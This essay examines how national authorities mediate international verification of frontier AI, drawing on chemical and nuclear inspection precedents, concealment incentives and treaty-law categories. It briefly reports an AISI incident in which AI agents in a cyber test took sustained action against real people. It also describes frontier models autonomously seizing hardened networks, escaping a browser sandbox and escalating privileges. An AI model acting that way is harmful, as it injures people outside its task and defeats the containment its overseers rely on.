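# National authorities shielding strategically important AI programs from international verification

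## National authorities and what inspectors depend on them for

A national authority is the office that a state appoints to deal with an international inspectorate. The inspectorate for chemical weapons is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, and the one for nuclear material is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna. The national authority collects declarations from the state's firms and agencies, sends them to the inspectorate, and receives the inspectors who come to check them. A declaration is the state's formal statement of the sites, materials or activities that a treaty covers.

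Such offices exist because treaties bind states. The OPCW has no legal authority over a dye factory in Gujarat or a solvent plant in Ohio, and could hardly find every such plant by itself, so it works through governments, which do have that authority. The arrangement is sensible when a government wants inspectors to see what it sees, but much less reliable when the government wants to hide a program, because the office that answers the inspectors' questions works for that government.

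Artificial intelligence may prove to be such a case. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes in *Verification of Frontier AI* that major powers increasingly see frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, as a national security priority. No treaty with an AI inspectorate is in force, so AI verification between states exists only as proposals, and the working examples of verification are chemical and nuclear.

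### From the firm to the inspection report

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons and opens the civilian chemical industry to inspection, because many ingredients of a weapon also have ordinary uses. Article VII requires each state to pass legislation forbidding people and companies to do what the treaty forbids, to tell the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) which measures it has taken, and to designate or set up a National Authority as the focal point for the OPCW and other states. The OPCW says these measures are important because its inspections are intrusive and cover private firms as well as government plants. Under Article VI, states must also ensure that toxic chemicals are used only for peaceful purposes anywhere under their jurisdiction or control. In practice, this means they have to regulate and oversee chemical activity,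 according to *National Implementation Measures* by VERTIC, a London organisation that helps states write such laws.

States have wide discretion in how they set up the authority. In a country with little chemical industry, it may be one or two people in an existing ministry, while a country with a large industry, or with weapons to destroy, may need a standalone agency. Some authorities run all national implementation. Others only pass messages between the OPCW and the departments that hold the information, and may have no way of knowing whether a defense ministry has told them everything.

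Thiodiglycol is used in inks and dyes, but it can also be made into mustard gas. National law would require a firm that made thirty tonnes of it a year to report its output to the national authority. An Indian legal text on the Chemical Weapons Convention, in the Indian Kanoon database, describes the authority's work as the continuous and time-bound collection of data from industrial units all over the country. The OPCW depends on the authority for the list of sites from which it picks its routine inspections. If the authority never hears of the plant, or leaves it out, the plant will be missing from that list.

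The authority then adds the information in the firm's return to the state's annual declaration, which is due within ninety days of the end of the year. The declaration gives the plant's name and location and the tonnages it made, processed or consumed. The OPCW takes these figures from the authority too. Trade figures have a second source, because when the firm sells thiodiglycol abroad, the buyer's government declares the import and the OPCW can compare the two figures. A mismatch doesn't necessarily mean that anybody lied, since a customs office that doesn't communicate with the national authority can cause errors in a declaration. Enforcing the rules on this trade takes both national laws and effective cooperation between agencies, according to the OPCW's *National Implementation Framework*.

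The OPCW selects the plant for a routine inspection. For this class of chemical, it must give the state at least forty-eight hours' notice before the team reaches the plant. The inspectors cannot get there without the state's help. The state issues their visas (the Convention calls for multiple-entry visas valid for at least two years), may object in advance to individual inspectors, and supplies escorts who accompany the team throughout its stay in the country.

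Once at the plant, the inspectors try to confirm that nobody is making a warfare agent there, that the quantities match the declaration, and that no thiodiglycol has gone missing. They may read records, walk through the production area and ask for samples, which plant staff or the state's representatives normally take while the inspectors watch. They may also interview employees with a state representative in the room. If something is unclear, they put the question through the state's representative, so the answers, like the declared figures, reach them through the government under inspection.

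The team gives the state its preliminary findings within a day of finishing the inspection and completes a factual report within ten days. The report must also describe how the state cooperated, and the state may attach comments. If doubts remain, the OPCW's Director-General first asks the state to clear them up. If the state fails to do so, or if the facts suggest a breach, the Director-General informs the Executive Council, which has forty-one member states.

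A dishonest authority can do more damage at some of these steps than at others. If it reports a false tonnage, inspectors can compare the figure with the plant's logbooks, storage tanks and sales. If it issues a visa late or provides an evasive escort, they know that it happened and can report it. But if it omits a site, they may see no sign of the omission, because routine inspections go only to places that the state has declared.

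On paper, the Convention's remedy for this is the challenge inspection, which lets one party request a short-notice inspection of any site in another, declared or not. The inspected state may then use managed access, under which agreed limits, such as covered equipment or fixed routes, protect its secrets while the team gets an answer to its question. But some state has to make the accusation, and Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari observe in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* that governments have historically not used this right when the violator was backed by a great power.

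### Correctness and completeness

The nuclear counterpart of the chemical national authority is the state system of accounting for and control of nuclear material. Safeguards agreements with the IAEA oblige a state to keep one, and a nuclear regulator often runs it. The system records how much uranium and plutonium entered and left each facility and how much was there at the last stocktaking, and the state reports these figures to the IAEA. IAEA inspectors check the figures against their own measurements, though some agreements allow a state to keep certain military material outside the system.

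Nuclear inspectors assess whether a state's declaration is correct and complete. It is correct if what the state declared is true, and complete if it omits nothing the state should have declared. Inspectors can establish correctness to a high standard and still know nothing about completeness.

Suppose a state has eight plants that fall under a treaty but declares only seven. Inspectors visit those seven, weigh every drum and find each figure correct to the kilogram. Their reports would be identical if the state had only seven plants and declared them all. Because the evidence is equally likely in both cases, it does not change the odds that the state has a hidden plant. An analyst who put the chance at one in ten before the inspections should still put it at one in ten afterwards.

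The example assumes that the eighth plant has no dealings with the other seven. If it gets its raw material from one of them, a gap in that plant's records may reveal it. But a state that plans ahead will supply the secret plant from somewhere else, and then inspecting the declared sites more carefully will not reveal it.

### What an AI agreement might have states declare

Inspectors need things they can count. Algorithms and data are easy to copy, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board judges that current techniques for looking inside a model are inadequate for verifying its inner workings to another party. The Board sees more promise in computing power. Training a frontier model takes a great deal of it, and the amount has doubled roughly every six months for a decade. The machines are housed in large data centers that are hard to overlook. A single company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90%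 of the world's most advanced AI chips, so inspectors would have to start counting in only a few places.

A state's AI declaration might therefore cover the locations of its data centers, the number of AI chips it uses and their energy consumption or computing capacity, and its large training runs. The Board's list of what an agreement could verify also includes developers' training data and whether AI systems follow declared protocols.

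Computer scientists are discussing a notification scheme for training runs, according to the Board. A developer would notify its host government, or a designated international body, before training a highly capable model. The company supplying the computing power would check the notification before granting access to its machines. The rule would at first apply only to large runs.

If that notice goes to the host government, a national authority sits between the developer and the international inspectorate, just as it does in chemistry. If it goes straight to an international body, inspectors can compare it with what the state declares, although the state could still forbid the developer to send the notice.

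Andersson Sundén and his two co-authors, whose proposal came out of a research workshop in April 2026, would set up the inspectorate as a new organisation modelled on the OPCW, mostly because of the OPCW's long experience with private industry, where most frontier AI development takes place. They also looked at 99 verification mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. Bilateral treaties relied on the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time. Multilateral treaties used inspectors from an institution 47.4% of the time, about ten times the bilateral rate. They attribute the difference to the difficulty of coordinating hundreds of mutual inspections, and add that states find it harder to dismiss a neutral secretariat's findings as political. The figures record what negotiators chose and don't measure whether those choices caught more cheating. The three also set aside the question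 of whether the United States and China would agree to any such treaty.

Chemical inspections are an imperfect model for AI inspections. Sarin has no civilian use, but the OPCW's industry inspections also deal with chemicals that do, such as thiodiglycol. AI chips also have both kinds of use, since the same cluster can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. But a chemist can identify thiodiglycol from a sample, while a rack of chips looks the same whatever it is computing. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that tamper-detecting meters could record power use and the traffic between chips but could not show what the chips were computing. An inspector who has counted every chip in the hall would still depend on the operator or the national authority to say what they are for.

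Staffing could deepen that dependence. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that inspectors at the OPCW and the IAEA earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at the AI frontier earn $500,000 to $3 million. AI capabilities also change every six to 24 months, whereas the chemical inspection protocols of 1997 still largely hold. An inspectorate that pays less than the laboratories and uses outdated protocols will often need its hosts to explain what its inspectors are looking at.

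It can also be unclear which state should declare a data center, because developers can rent capacity in another jurisdiction. Governments already disagree about this practice. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to tighten China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centers where Chinese entities rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). An agreement would have to settle whether the host state, the tenant's state, or both declare such a site, because otherwise each authority could leave it to the other.

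### Diplomacy in late 2026

Talks between the two leading AI powers have been far less detailed than this. China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reports in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side.

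Later that month, around Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two governments announced that the dialogue would continue. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Chinese version, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), describes it more plainly as an exchange of views on AI's risks and benefits and a communication channel for AI-related incidents.

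Bessent outlined part of the agenda on 10 November, saying he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). An inspectorate would also want shared testing methods, but comparing methods would not oblige governments to declare anything. Neither Bessent's outline nor Xinhua's includes declarations or inspections.

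Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This commitment comes closer to arms control than anything else in the talks. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement released after the meeting contains it. Neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, and the two have yet to decide which operations count as major military actions.

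Even the details of the incident channel were still to come on the day of the summit, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. The two governments set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, and the presidents were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. At the Shenzhen meeting, Xi called for closer coordination on AI security risks. Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit there that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, which would presumably include an international inspectorate.

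## Why a government may hide AI programs that it would not hide in chemistry

Trump's objection to global regulation suggests that an AI inspectorate is a long way off. Suppose, though, that governments agreed to one and that each appointed a national authority to report to it. There is a simple argument for expecting some of those authorities to hide things:

1. The inspectorate depends on the national authority for declarations and access.
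2. The national authority answers to its government.
3. Frontier AI gives that government a military or intelligence advantage.
4. The advantage outweighs the expected cost of getting caught.
5. So the authority will shield the program.

A state shields a program when it uses law, silence, false figures or restricted access to keep the program from the inspectorate. The first two premises apply equally to chemistry and AI, yet a government has no obvious reason to hide an ordinary dye factory. Any greater reason to hide an AI program must therefore come from premises 3 and 4.

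### Whom the authority works for

Premise 1 describes the chemical and nuclear systems well, but negotiators could make it less true of AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check how a state uses its AI chips. Three rely on hardware: security features inside the chips, taps on the connections between them, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and other states' intelligence agencies. A suspicious state could do the intelligence work without the host's help, but someone has to allow the hardware into the building. Engineers also have not yet built or stress-tested much of that hardware. For now, an AI inspectorate would therefore depend on national authorities about as heavily as the OPCW does.

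Premise 2 is true as a matter of law, since the authority is a government office, but in practice its officials may have other loyalties too. Before the United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, the U.S. Commerce Department told a congressional committee that its export bureau would act as the liaison with industry. The department promised both to implement the treaty fully and to protect company secrets as much as possible. On its draft forms, it requested only what the Convention specifically required. An honest authority of this kind will send the inspectorate little more than the treaty requires.

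Officials can also be more candid than their ministers might like. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people. AISI paused its riskiest tests, and its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains what it changed. A national authority with that culture might well refuse to sign a false declaration. But AISI was reporting its own accident, which is easier than exposing another department's secret. Even an honest official can declare only what the defense ministry reveals, so making the authority independent does more to prevent deliberate lies than to prevent declarations that are unknowingly incomplete.

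The people who understand frontier models best may not be independent. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence service, was taking a key role in the US government's voluntary program for testing models. An authority that turned to the NSA for technical advice would be consulting an agency with its own uses for the technology.

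### What frontier AI is worth to a government

The best public evidence for premise 3 comes from computer attacks. AISI builds "cyber ranges", simulated company networks that a model tries to take over. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in the spring of 2026, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed one range in six of ten attempts and a second in three of ten. Those networks were small and undefended, and the model started with access to them.

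AISI then built a harder range, called Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. It had stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Each model was given network access but no login, and was told to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research part of the network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that these two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The successful models devised experiments and built or repaired their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

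The test was easier than a real attack because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, the network had no human defenders, and a misconfigured router let the models pose as machines already inside it. Peter Haigh of the UK National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organization, but he thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own. For a spy agency, the lack of defenders matters more than the lack of safeguards, because a laboratory can give its own government a model without safeguards, while a foreign weapons institute will presumably have people watching its network.

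OpenAI had already reached a similar view of Astra. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, it rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first time it had given any model that rating. Under OpenAI's rules, a model qualifies if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a broad goal. In expert-led tests, Astra escaped a hardened browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer underneath. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

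OpenAI was evaluating its own model, so outside tests are useful. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that Astra's success rate on "Hard" challenges was 39 percent, compared with 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This seems to be a large improvement, but neither model solved any of the "Elite" challenges, which are the most difficult.

Armed forces and spy agencies are acting as though these abilities are useful. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) reports that Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, head of US Army Cyber Command, said in October that his command was applying AI agents to missions to secure, defend "or attack the network", with humans checking their work. The evidence about spy agencies is weaker because it rests on unnamed sources. *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos* (Paganini, 2026) relays a Financial Times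 report that Anthropic had placed about six engineers at the NSA to help it use Mythos for offensive operations. Two people familiar with the arrangement said the model would help to enter networks in countries such as China or Iran. It was unclear whether the engineers worked on live operations.

Premise 3 therefore looks sound, at least for cyber operations. But a government can have a military advantage without hiding it. The US Army talks about its AI agents at conferences, and NATO uses OpenAI's models to defend its networks with the company's public support. A government's incentive to shield a program depends on the extra benefit of keeping it secret.

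Hiding an AI program could benefit a state in several ways. A software flaw is valuable only until the software's owner learns of it and fixes it, so a state has reason to hide the flaws its models have found. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that disclosing even basic facts, such as where a data center is or how much computing it can do, might reveal other strategically sensitive information. And if an agreement limited training, secrecy would let a state exceed the limit while its rivals kept to it. I expect this last benefit to be the largest where such a limit exists.

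A secret lead may also be short. Haigh cited AISI reporting that open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the frontier by four to six months in cyber ability, down from AISI's 2025 estimate of six to ten months. On that basis, he expected models comparable to Astra to be openly available during 2027. But a short lead can be worth having when progress is fast. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber task that models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a state six months ahead of its rivals could automate cyber tasks about 2.4 times as long as theirs.

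### Why chemical companies supported inspections

American chemical companies faced a similar choice about openness in the 1990s, and their associations supported inspections. The Federation of American Scientists' *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective* reports that the Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose 193 members held more than 90 percent of US capacity for basic chemicals, had backed the Chemical Weapons Convention for over a decade. Associations of smaller manufacturers, drug companies and biotechnology firms also supported ratification. The Chemical Manufacturers Association's president said that senators acted surprised whenever he came to promote the treaty (Remillard 1997, *U.S. Chemical Executive Backs Chemical Weapons Convention*).

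The chemical companies had several possible motives for supporting the ban on chemical weapons. One was to repair the industry's reputation, which had suffered from Agent Orange, the defoliant that US forces sprayed in Vietnam. Another was trade, because the Convention restricts sales of certain chemicals to countries that stay outside it. Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, which opposed the treaty, linked the association's support to the prospect of selling more dangerous chemicals to countries like Iran. Even on that account, the companies expected to do better inside the treaty than outside it.

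The National Center for Public Policy Research's *The Case Against the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997) warned that as many as 8,000 companies might have to file reports, four times the 2,000 or so that the treaty's supporters expected it to affect. It added that trial inspections sponsored by the US government suggested companies would lose confidential business information. These worries were reasonable, but they concerned costs and trade secrets, and managed access can deal with much of that.

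A government would gain almost nothing by hiding a plant that makes thiodiglycol for dyes. The plant's owner would save some paperwork, avoid an inspection and perhaps protect a production method, at the risk of breaking national law. But the government would risk its standing under the treaty for a dye company's convenience, and its army would be no stronger. It has a strong reason to hide the plant only if the plant serves a weapons program, and governments with such programs have lied, as Syria did.

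Chemistry poses a similar problem, because chemical plants are also dual-use and most of them are innocent, and the Convention has operated despite it for almost thirty years. But a chemical plant has to divert some of its product to make a weapon, and the missing tonnes may show up in its accounts. When an intelligence agency copies a commercial model, the company still has the original, so there is no shortfall to detect.

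A military copy of an AI model would also look the same as a civilian one. The Soviet SS-20 and SS-25 missiles had identical first stages, but the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned only the SS-20, and inspectors told them apart by their neutron signatures. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* points out that AI models offer no comparable signal. In addition, most of the chemical sites on the inspectors' list are of no military interest to the governments that declare them, whereas a list of frontier data centers would consist largely of sites that those governments consider strategic.

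### When concealment pays

Premise 4 compares a gain with a risk. Let G be what a government gains by hiding a program, L what it loses if it gets caught, and p the probability that it gets caught over the life of the program. Concealment pays, on average, when:

G > p × L

Detection therefore deters the government only when p is greater than G divided by L. The numbers below are invented, and only their proportions matter. The loss starts at 20, and then both the loss and the gain change to show what happens when rivals respond by racing, that is, by abandoning restraint and building the most powerful systems they can.

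| Illustrative case | G | L | Deterred when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chemical plant | 1 | 20 | 5% |
| Military AI program | 10 | 20 | 50% |
| AI program; rivals race if they catch it | 10 | 30 | 33% |
| AI program; rivals are already racing | 15 | 20 | 75% |
| Rivals are racing and the agreement is failing | 15 | 12 | Never |

The first two rows have the same penalty, but the AI inspectorate needs a chance of detection ten times as high. A mediocre inspection system could therefore be good enough for chemistry but far too weak for AI.

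A race can raise or lower the detection chance needed to deter cheating. If exposure would start a race that the cheating state would rather avoid, the race adds to its loss, and a 33 percent chance of detection is enough. But if the state suspects that its rivals are already cheating, that suspicion can lead it to cheat too, because complying would mean falling behind. Baker and colleagues similarly warn that one-sided restraint could put a state at a strategic disadvantage. Hiding a program then brings the original gain of 10 and avoids a disadvantage of, say, 5. In the last row, the state also has less to lose because the agreement is falling apart anyway. The gain then exceeds the whole loss, so even certain detection would not deter the state.

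The timing of detection also matters. An inspectorate with about a 6.7 percent chance of finding a hidden program each year has a 50 percent chance of finding it within ten years. That might be enough against a nuclear program that takes a decade. But an AI program could deliver its advantage within a year, when the chance of detection would still be only 6.7 percent. A later discovery could still bring punishment, but the state would already have used its lead.

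The formula assumes that a state keeps its gain after exposure. If exposure wiped out the gain, concealment would be worthwhile only when (1 − p) × G was greater than p × L, and the threshold for the military AI program would fall from 50 to 33 percent. An agreement that could shut down a hidden program quickly would therefore need a lower chance of detection than one that could only impose sanctions.

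Nobody knows the real values. L may be small for the United States or China, since other governments would hesitate to punish either. Estimates of p depend partly on hardware that does not exist yet. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that experts disagree on whether states could use such hardware to check one another. Optimists think tens of millions of dollars and two years would get it into production at scale, while pessimists think it is impossible. Premise 4 could easily be true for some governments and not others.

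### Governments with reasons to be open

Some governments, however, may want to be inspected. A state that has held back from dangerous AI work gains little if its rivals don't believe it, and verification offers a way to convince them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists this among the main purposes of verification, alongside catching and deterring violations. British Prime Minister Andy Burnham has said he hopes for a global agreement on AI and will put the issue at the top of the agenda when Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

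This objection is serious, but the calculation can account for it. A government that wants its rivals to stay restrained has more to lose if they discover it cheating, so its L is higher. The objection is weaker against a government that wants to prove restraint in most places while hiding one program, because the more convincing its open sites are, the less reason others have to look for a hidden one.

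Commercial incentives also favor openness. Most frontier AI work is commercial, and companies want customers to know how capable their models are. OpenAI itself announced Astra's Critical rating. A laboratory that trained a frontier model in secret could not sell it, so its government would presumably have to pay for the training, and an openly sold model might match the secret one within a few months. For most governments, using a commercial model would be cheaper.

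Using a commercial model is much easier to hide than training one. At $168 a run, a thousand attacks like the one on Zero Energy would cost $168,000, and the computing would blend in with ordinary commercial work. If the agreement required states to declare only data centers, chips and large training runs, a government could comply fully without disclosing the attacks. Extending the agreement to military uses would require governments to disclose what they most want to keep secret, which would give them more reason to lie.

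Premise 5 is therefore too strong. The premises show only that a national authority has reason to shield particular things, such as a classified training run above an agreed limit or the use of a commercial model to break into foreign networks. Its government has little reason to hide most of the country's AI industry. A government can also shield these things without lying. While the agreement is still under negotiation, it can ask for a national-security exclusion, a written right to keep certain sites or activities outside verification. Keeping them secret would then not violate the agreement, so the government would get most of the benefit of secrecy without the risk of being caught in a violation.

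## Exclusion, concealment, understatement and ignorance

A national-security exclusion can leave an inspectorate knowing as little about a site as a lie would, although the state that uses one has kept its word. Four situations can produce the same gap in what inspectors know:

- Exclusion: the agreement allows the state to leave a site or activity out of its declaration.
- Concealment: the state leaves out a site or activity that the agreement obliges it to declare.
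- Understatement: the state declares a site but gives a false account of its size or purpose.
- Ignorance: the national authority passes on a false or incomplete declaration because its own military, or a firm, deceived it or kept it out.

Ignorance can overlap with concealment and understatement because it describes what one office knew rather than what the state did. If a defense ministry hides a data center from the national authority, the state has concealed the site and the authority is ignorant of it.

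### What inspectors see and what would count as proof

An exclusion lets a state keep certain material or sites from inspectors, and the agreement determines how much inspectors learn about what is excluded. States without nuclear weapons may take nuclear material out of safeguards for a permitted military use, such as submarine propulsion. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary, the state must first inform the agency and promise not to use the material in weapons. The two then agree, as far as possible, on the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply. Inspectors cannot check the material during that time, but they know it exists. Other exclusions reveal less, such as the American right to keep nuclear sites of direct national-security significance away from the IAEA. To prove that an exclusion applies, a state cites the clause and shows that the site meets its terms.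 The state has not broken the agreement, so the only remedy is to renegotiate it.

A domestic secrecy law does not create an exclusion. Germany once refused the ship *Wimbledon* passage through the Kiel Canal because of its own neutrality orders, although the Treaty of Versailles obliged it to let the ship pass. An international court rejected that defense in 1923. The International Law Commission, the UN body that codifies international law, cites the case in its draft commentary on state responsibility (2001) to support the rule that a state cannot use its own law to escape a treaty. The same rule would apply to a national authority that withheld a data center from verification because of its country's classification rules.

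When a state conceals a site, inspectors do not know about it until evidence arrives from elsewhere. They then have to prove that the site exists and that the state had a duty to declare it. If they prove both, the state is at fault. The duty can begin before a site is finished, since the IAEA's definition of an undeclared facility includes one still under construction. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that covert data centers may be difficult to detect, and they would rather track AI chips through the supply chain. If a country had bought a million chips and its declared sites held 900,000, inspectors would know that 100,000 were unaccounted for, but those chips could be in a covert data center, in a warehouse or across a border.

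If a declaration understates the number of chips, inspectors can show that it is false by counting them. A false statement of the chips' purpose is harder to disprove, because inspecting the hardware is not enough to establish how it is used. The IAEA calls the nuclear equivalent misuse. For example, an operator might irradiate undeclared uranium in a reactor whose location the state declared accurately, then remove the uranium with the plutonium formed in it. The state is at fault if it knew that its declaration was false. If a private operator deceived the state, whether the state is at fault depends on what it promised in the agreement.

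Inspectors cannot tell from a false declaration whether the national authority lied or did not know the truth. Proof that it did not know would have to come from inside the government, for example from letters in which the authority asked a ministry about a site and received a false answer.

When a national authority has been deceived, fault depends on who deceived it. Under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility (2001), the conduct of any state organ counts as the state's own, even if the organ exceeded its powers or disobeyed orders. A military that deceives the national authority therefore puts the state in breach, even if the authority acted in good faith.

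A firm's conduct counts as the state's only if the firm acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice applied a strict version of this test to the contras, the Nicaraguan rebels whom the United States supported. It held the United States responsible for its own support, but not for everything the contras did. By the same reasoning, a lie told by a laboratory with large defense contracts would not automatically count as its government's.

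If an agreement obliges a state to declare every large data center, the state breaches it by omitting one, even if a firm hid the data center from the authorities. If the state promised only reasonable efforts to find them, it has met its obligation as long as it searched diligently, even if a firm deceived it. Under the Commission's commentary, the treaty's drafters choose between these standards. The Court has also taken a middle position, holding Albania responsible for failing to warn of mines in its waters because it knew, or must have known, that they were there. A government would similarly struggle to claim that it did not know about a data center using as much electricity as a city.

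Ignorance and concealment also require different remedies. An authority that does not know about a program needs the power to enter military sites and audit firms, but those powers will do little good if the authority itself is concealing the site.

### Obstruction of access

Obstruction means refusing, delaying or restricting inspectors' access beyond what the agreement allows. It can occur in any of the four situations. Inspectors kept outside cannot tell whether officials are overprotecting a lawfully excluded room, hiding a data center, preventing a count of chips, or keeping out their own national authority as well.

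Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, argues that a state's refusal to cooperate with nuclear inspectors is enough for a finding of non-compliance, without proof that the state diverted nuclear material to weapons. A state may have good reason to close a site for a while, such as a serious safety problem, but it must then make a good-faith effort to satisfy the inspectors in some other way. If an AI agreement had the same rule, inspectors would not have to prove what was inside a site they could not enter.

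However, good access does not prove that a state is complying. Carlson's *Defining Noncompliance* compares five states that the IAEA's governing board had found non-compliant by 2009. Iraq, North Korea and Iran had obstructed safeguards, but Romania and Libya had not. Evidence can also disappear while a state has custody of it, as gas cylinders did in Syria.

### Five hypothetical AI cases

How these categories apply to AI depends on what states agree to declare. The table applies two hypothetical agreements to five hypothetical cases. The broad agreement requires a state to declare all large-scale computing on its territory or under its control anywhere, including military computing, along with the purpose of that computing and any modified versions of declared models. The narrow agreement covers only civil data centers on the state's territory and the number of chips in them. In every case,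 the national authority knows the facts.

| Hypothetical case | Broad agreement | Narrow agreement |
|---|---|---|
| A military data center that the state never lists | Concealment | Exclusion |
| A commercial cluster that runs classified training at night | Understatement of purpose | Exclusion |
| A declared cluster whose chip count is too low | Understatement of size | Understatement of size |
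| A state program that rents computing abroad | Concealment | Exclusion |
| An agency that secretly adapts a declared commercial model | Concealment | Exclusion |

Only the false chip count violates both agreements. Each of the other four cases violates one agreement and is lawful under the other.

Copying the language of nuclear safeguards into an AI agreement could exempt military data centers from verification. In states without nuclear weapons, IAEA safeguards apply to nuclear material "in all peaceful nuclear activities". Limiting safeguards to peaceful activities creates little risk there, because those states have promised not to build nuclear weapons and must inform the IAEA before using material for other military purposes. An AI agreement that covered only "peaceful" computing, without any such commitments, would leave out every military data center. If the agreement required states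 to report each excluded site, an unreported military data center would be a case of concealment rather than exclusion.

The night-time training is disputable because the stated purpose may be vague. A declaration that the cluster trains AI models would be true at any hour. Inspectors would have a stronger case if the state had to report each large training run. Scher and Thiergart describe compute accounting, in which a data center keeps a register of what its chips have done and inspectors check it, partly by running some of the work again. The aim is to show that too few chip-hours are unaccounted for to allow a violation. A cluster of 10,000 chips has 240,000 chip-hours a day. If its verified records covered 160,000, the operator would have to explain the other 80,000, though some of the chips may have been idle. If only staff with security clearances knew about the night-time training,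 the authority may not have known about it.

A low chip count is the clearest case of understatement, but a small error may be innocent. Suppose a state declares 20,000 chips and inspectors count 20,400. The extra 400 may have arrived after the declaration, or may be spares that the operator thought it could leave out. Carlson distinguishes a discrepancy, which a state can readily clear up, from an anomaly, which could indicate a serious violation. An agreement can prevent many of these disputes by fixing the date of the count and defining an AI chip. It would also need to set a minimum size for the sites that states must declare. Scher and Thiergart warn that this minimum may have to be quite low, because several sites with around 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large training run.

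Which state must declare rented computing depends on the meaning of "control". IAEA safeguards cover activities under a state's control anywhere, but the customer controls the work on rented chips while the data centre's owner controls the building. Drafters could divide the duty in the same way, requiring the host state to declare the building and the customer's state to declare the training. The host state may genuinely not know what the customer is doing. If it knows and helps anyway, it shares responsibility under the International Law Commission's articles, provided that the conduct would also be wrongful for the host state itself.

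The adapted model is the most disputable case. A list of data centers and large training runs would probably miss it, because adapting a model usually takes far less computing than training one. An agreement could instead apply to the model itself, as some IAEA agreements apply to particular facilities and equipment, which the state may not use for any military purpose. But a model, unlike a reactor, can be copied, and someone would have to decide when an adapted model becomes a new one. A rule broad enough to cover the agency's version could also require thousands of ordinary businesses to report theirs.

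### Whether intent matters

In four of the five cases, a government could say that it had misunderstood the agreement, and inspectors might be unable to disprove it. In *The Problem with Nuclear Mind Reading*, Acton (2009) argues that they should not have to, because the IAEA's investigators cannot assess a state's intentions, and emphasizing intent leads to irresolvable arguments and makes decisive action less likely. In *Acheson-Lilienthal Already Said It* (2009), he traces this view to an early American plan for international control of atomic energy. That plan would have made any national or private effort to mine uranium illegal, which would have given inspectors an advantage because "it is not the motive but the operation which is illegal".

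Carlson gives more weight to intent. A state may fail to declare something because of a misunderstanding, poor training or weak regulation, and he lists deliberate falsehoods and attempts to conceal among the signs that the failure was intentional. The IAEA's board has made similar distinctions. South Korea and Libya had both produced fissile material, which can fuel a bomb, without declaring it. The board found Libya non-compliant but not South Korea, whose experiments showed no weapons purpose and no plan to scale up.

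Knowing whether a state hid a site or forgot it also helps inspectors decide where to look next. Suppose that 10 percent of states that forget to declare a site have left out another important one, compared with 50 percent of states that hide a site on purpose. Inspectors who think the two explanations are equally likely should estimate a 30 percent chance that another site is missing. Evidence of forged records would raise that estimate to nearly 50 percent. These numbers are invented, but it is hard to dispute that evidence of deliberate concealment should raise the estimate.

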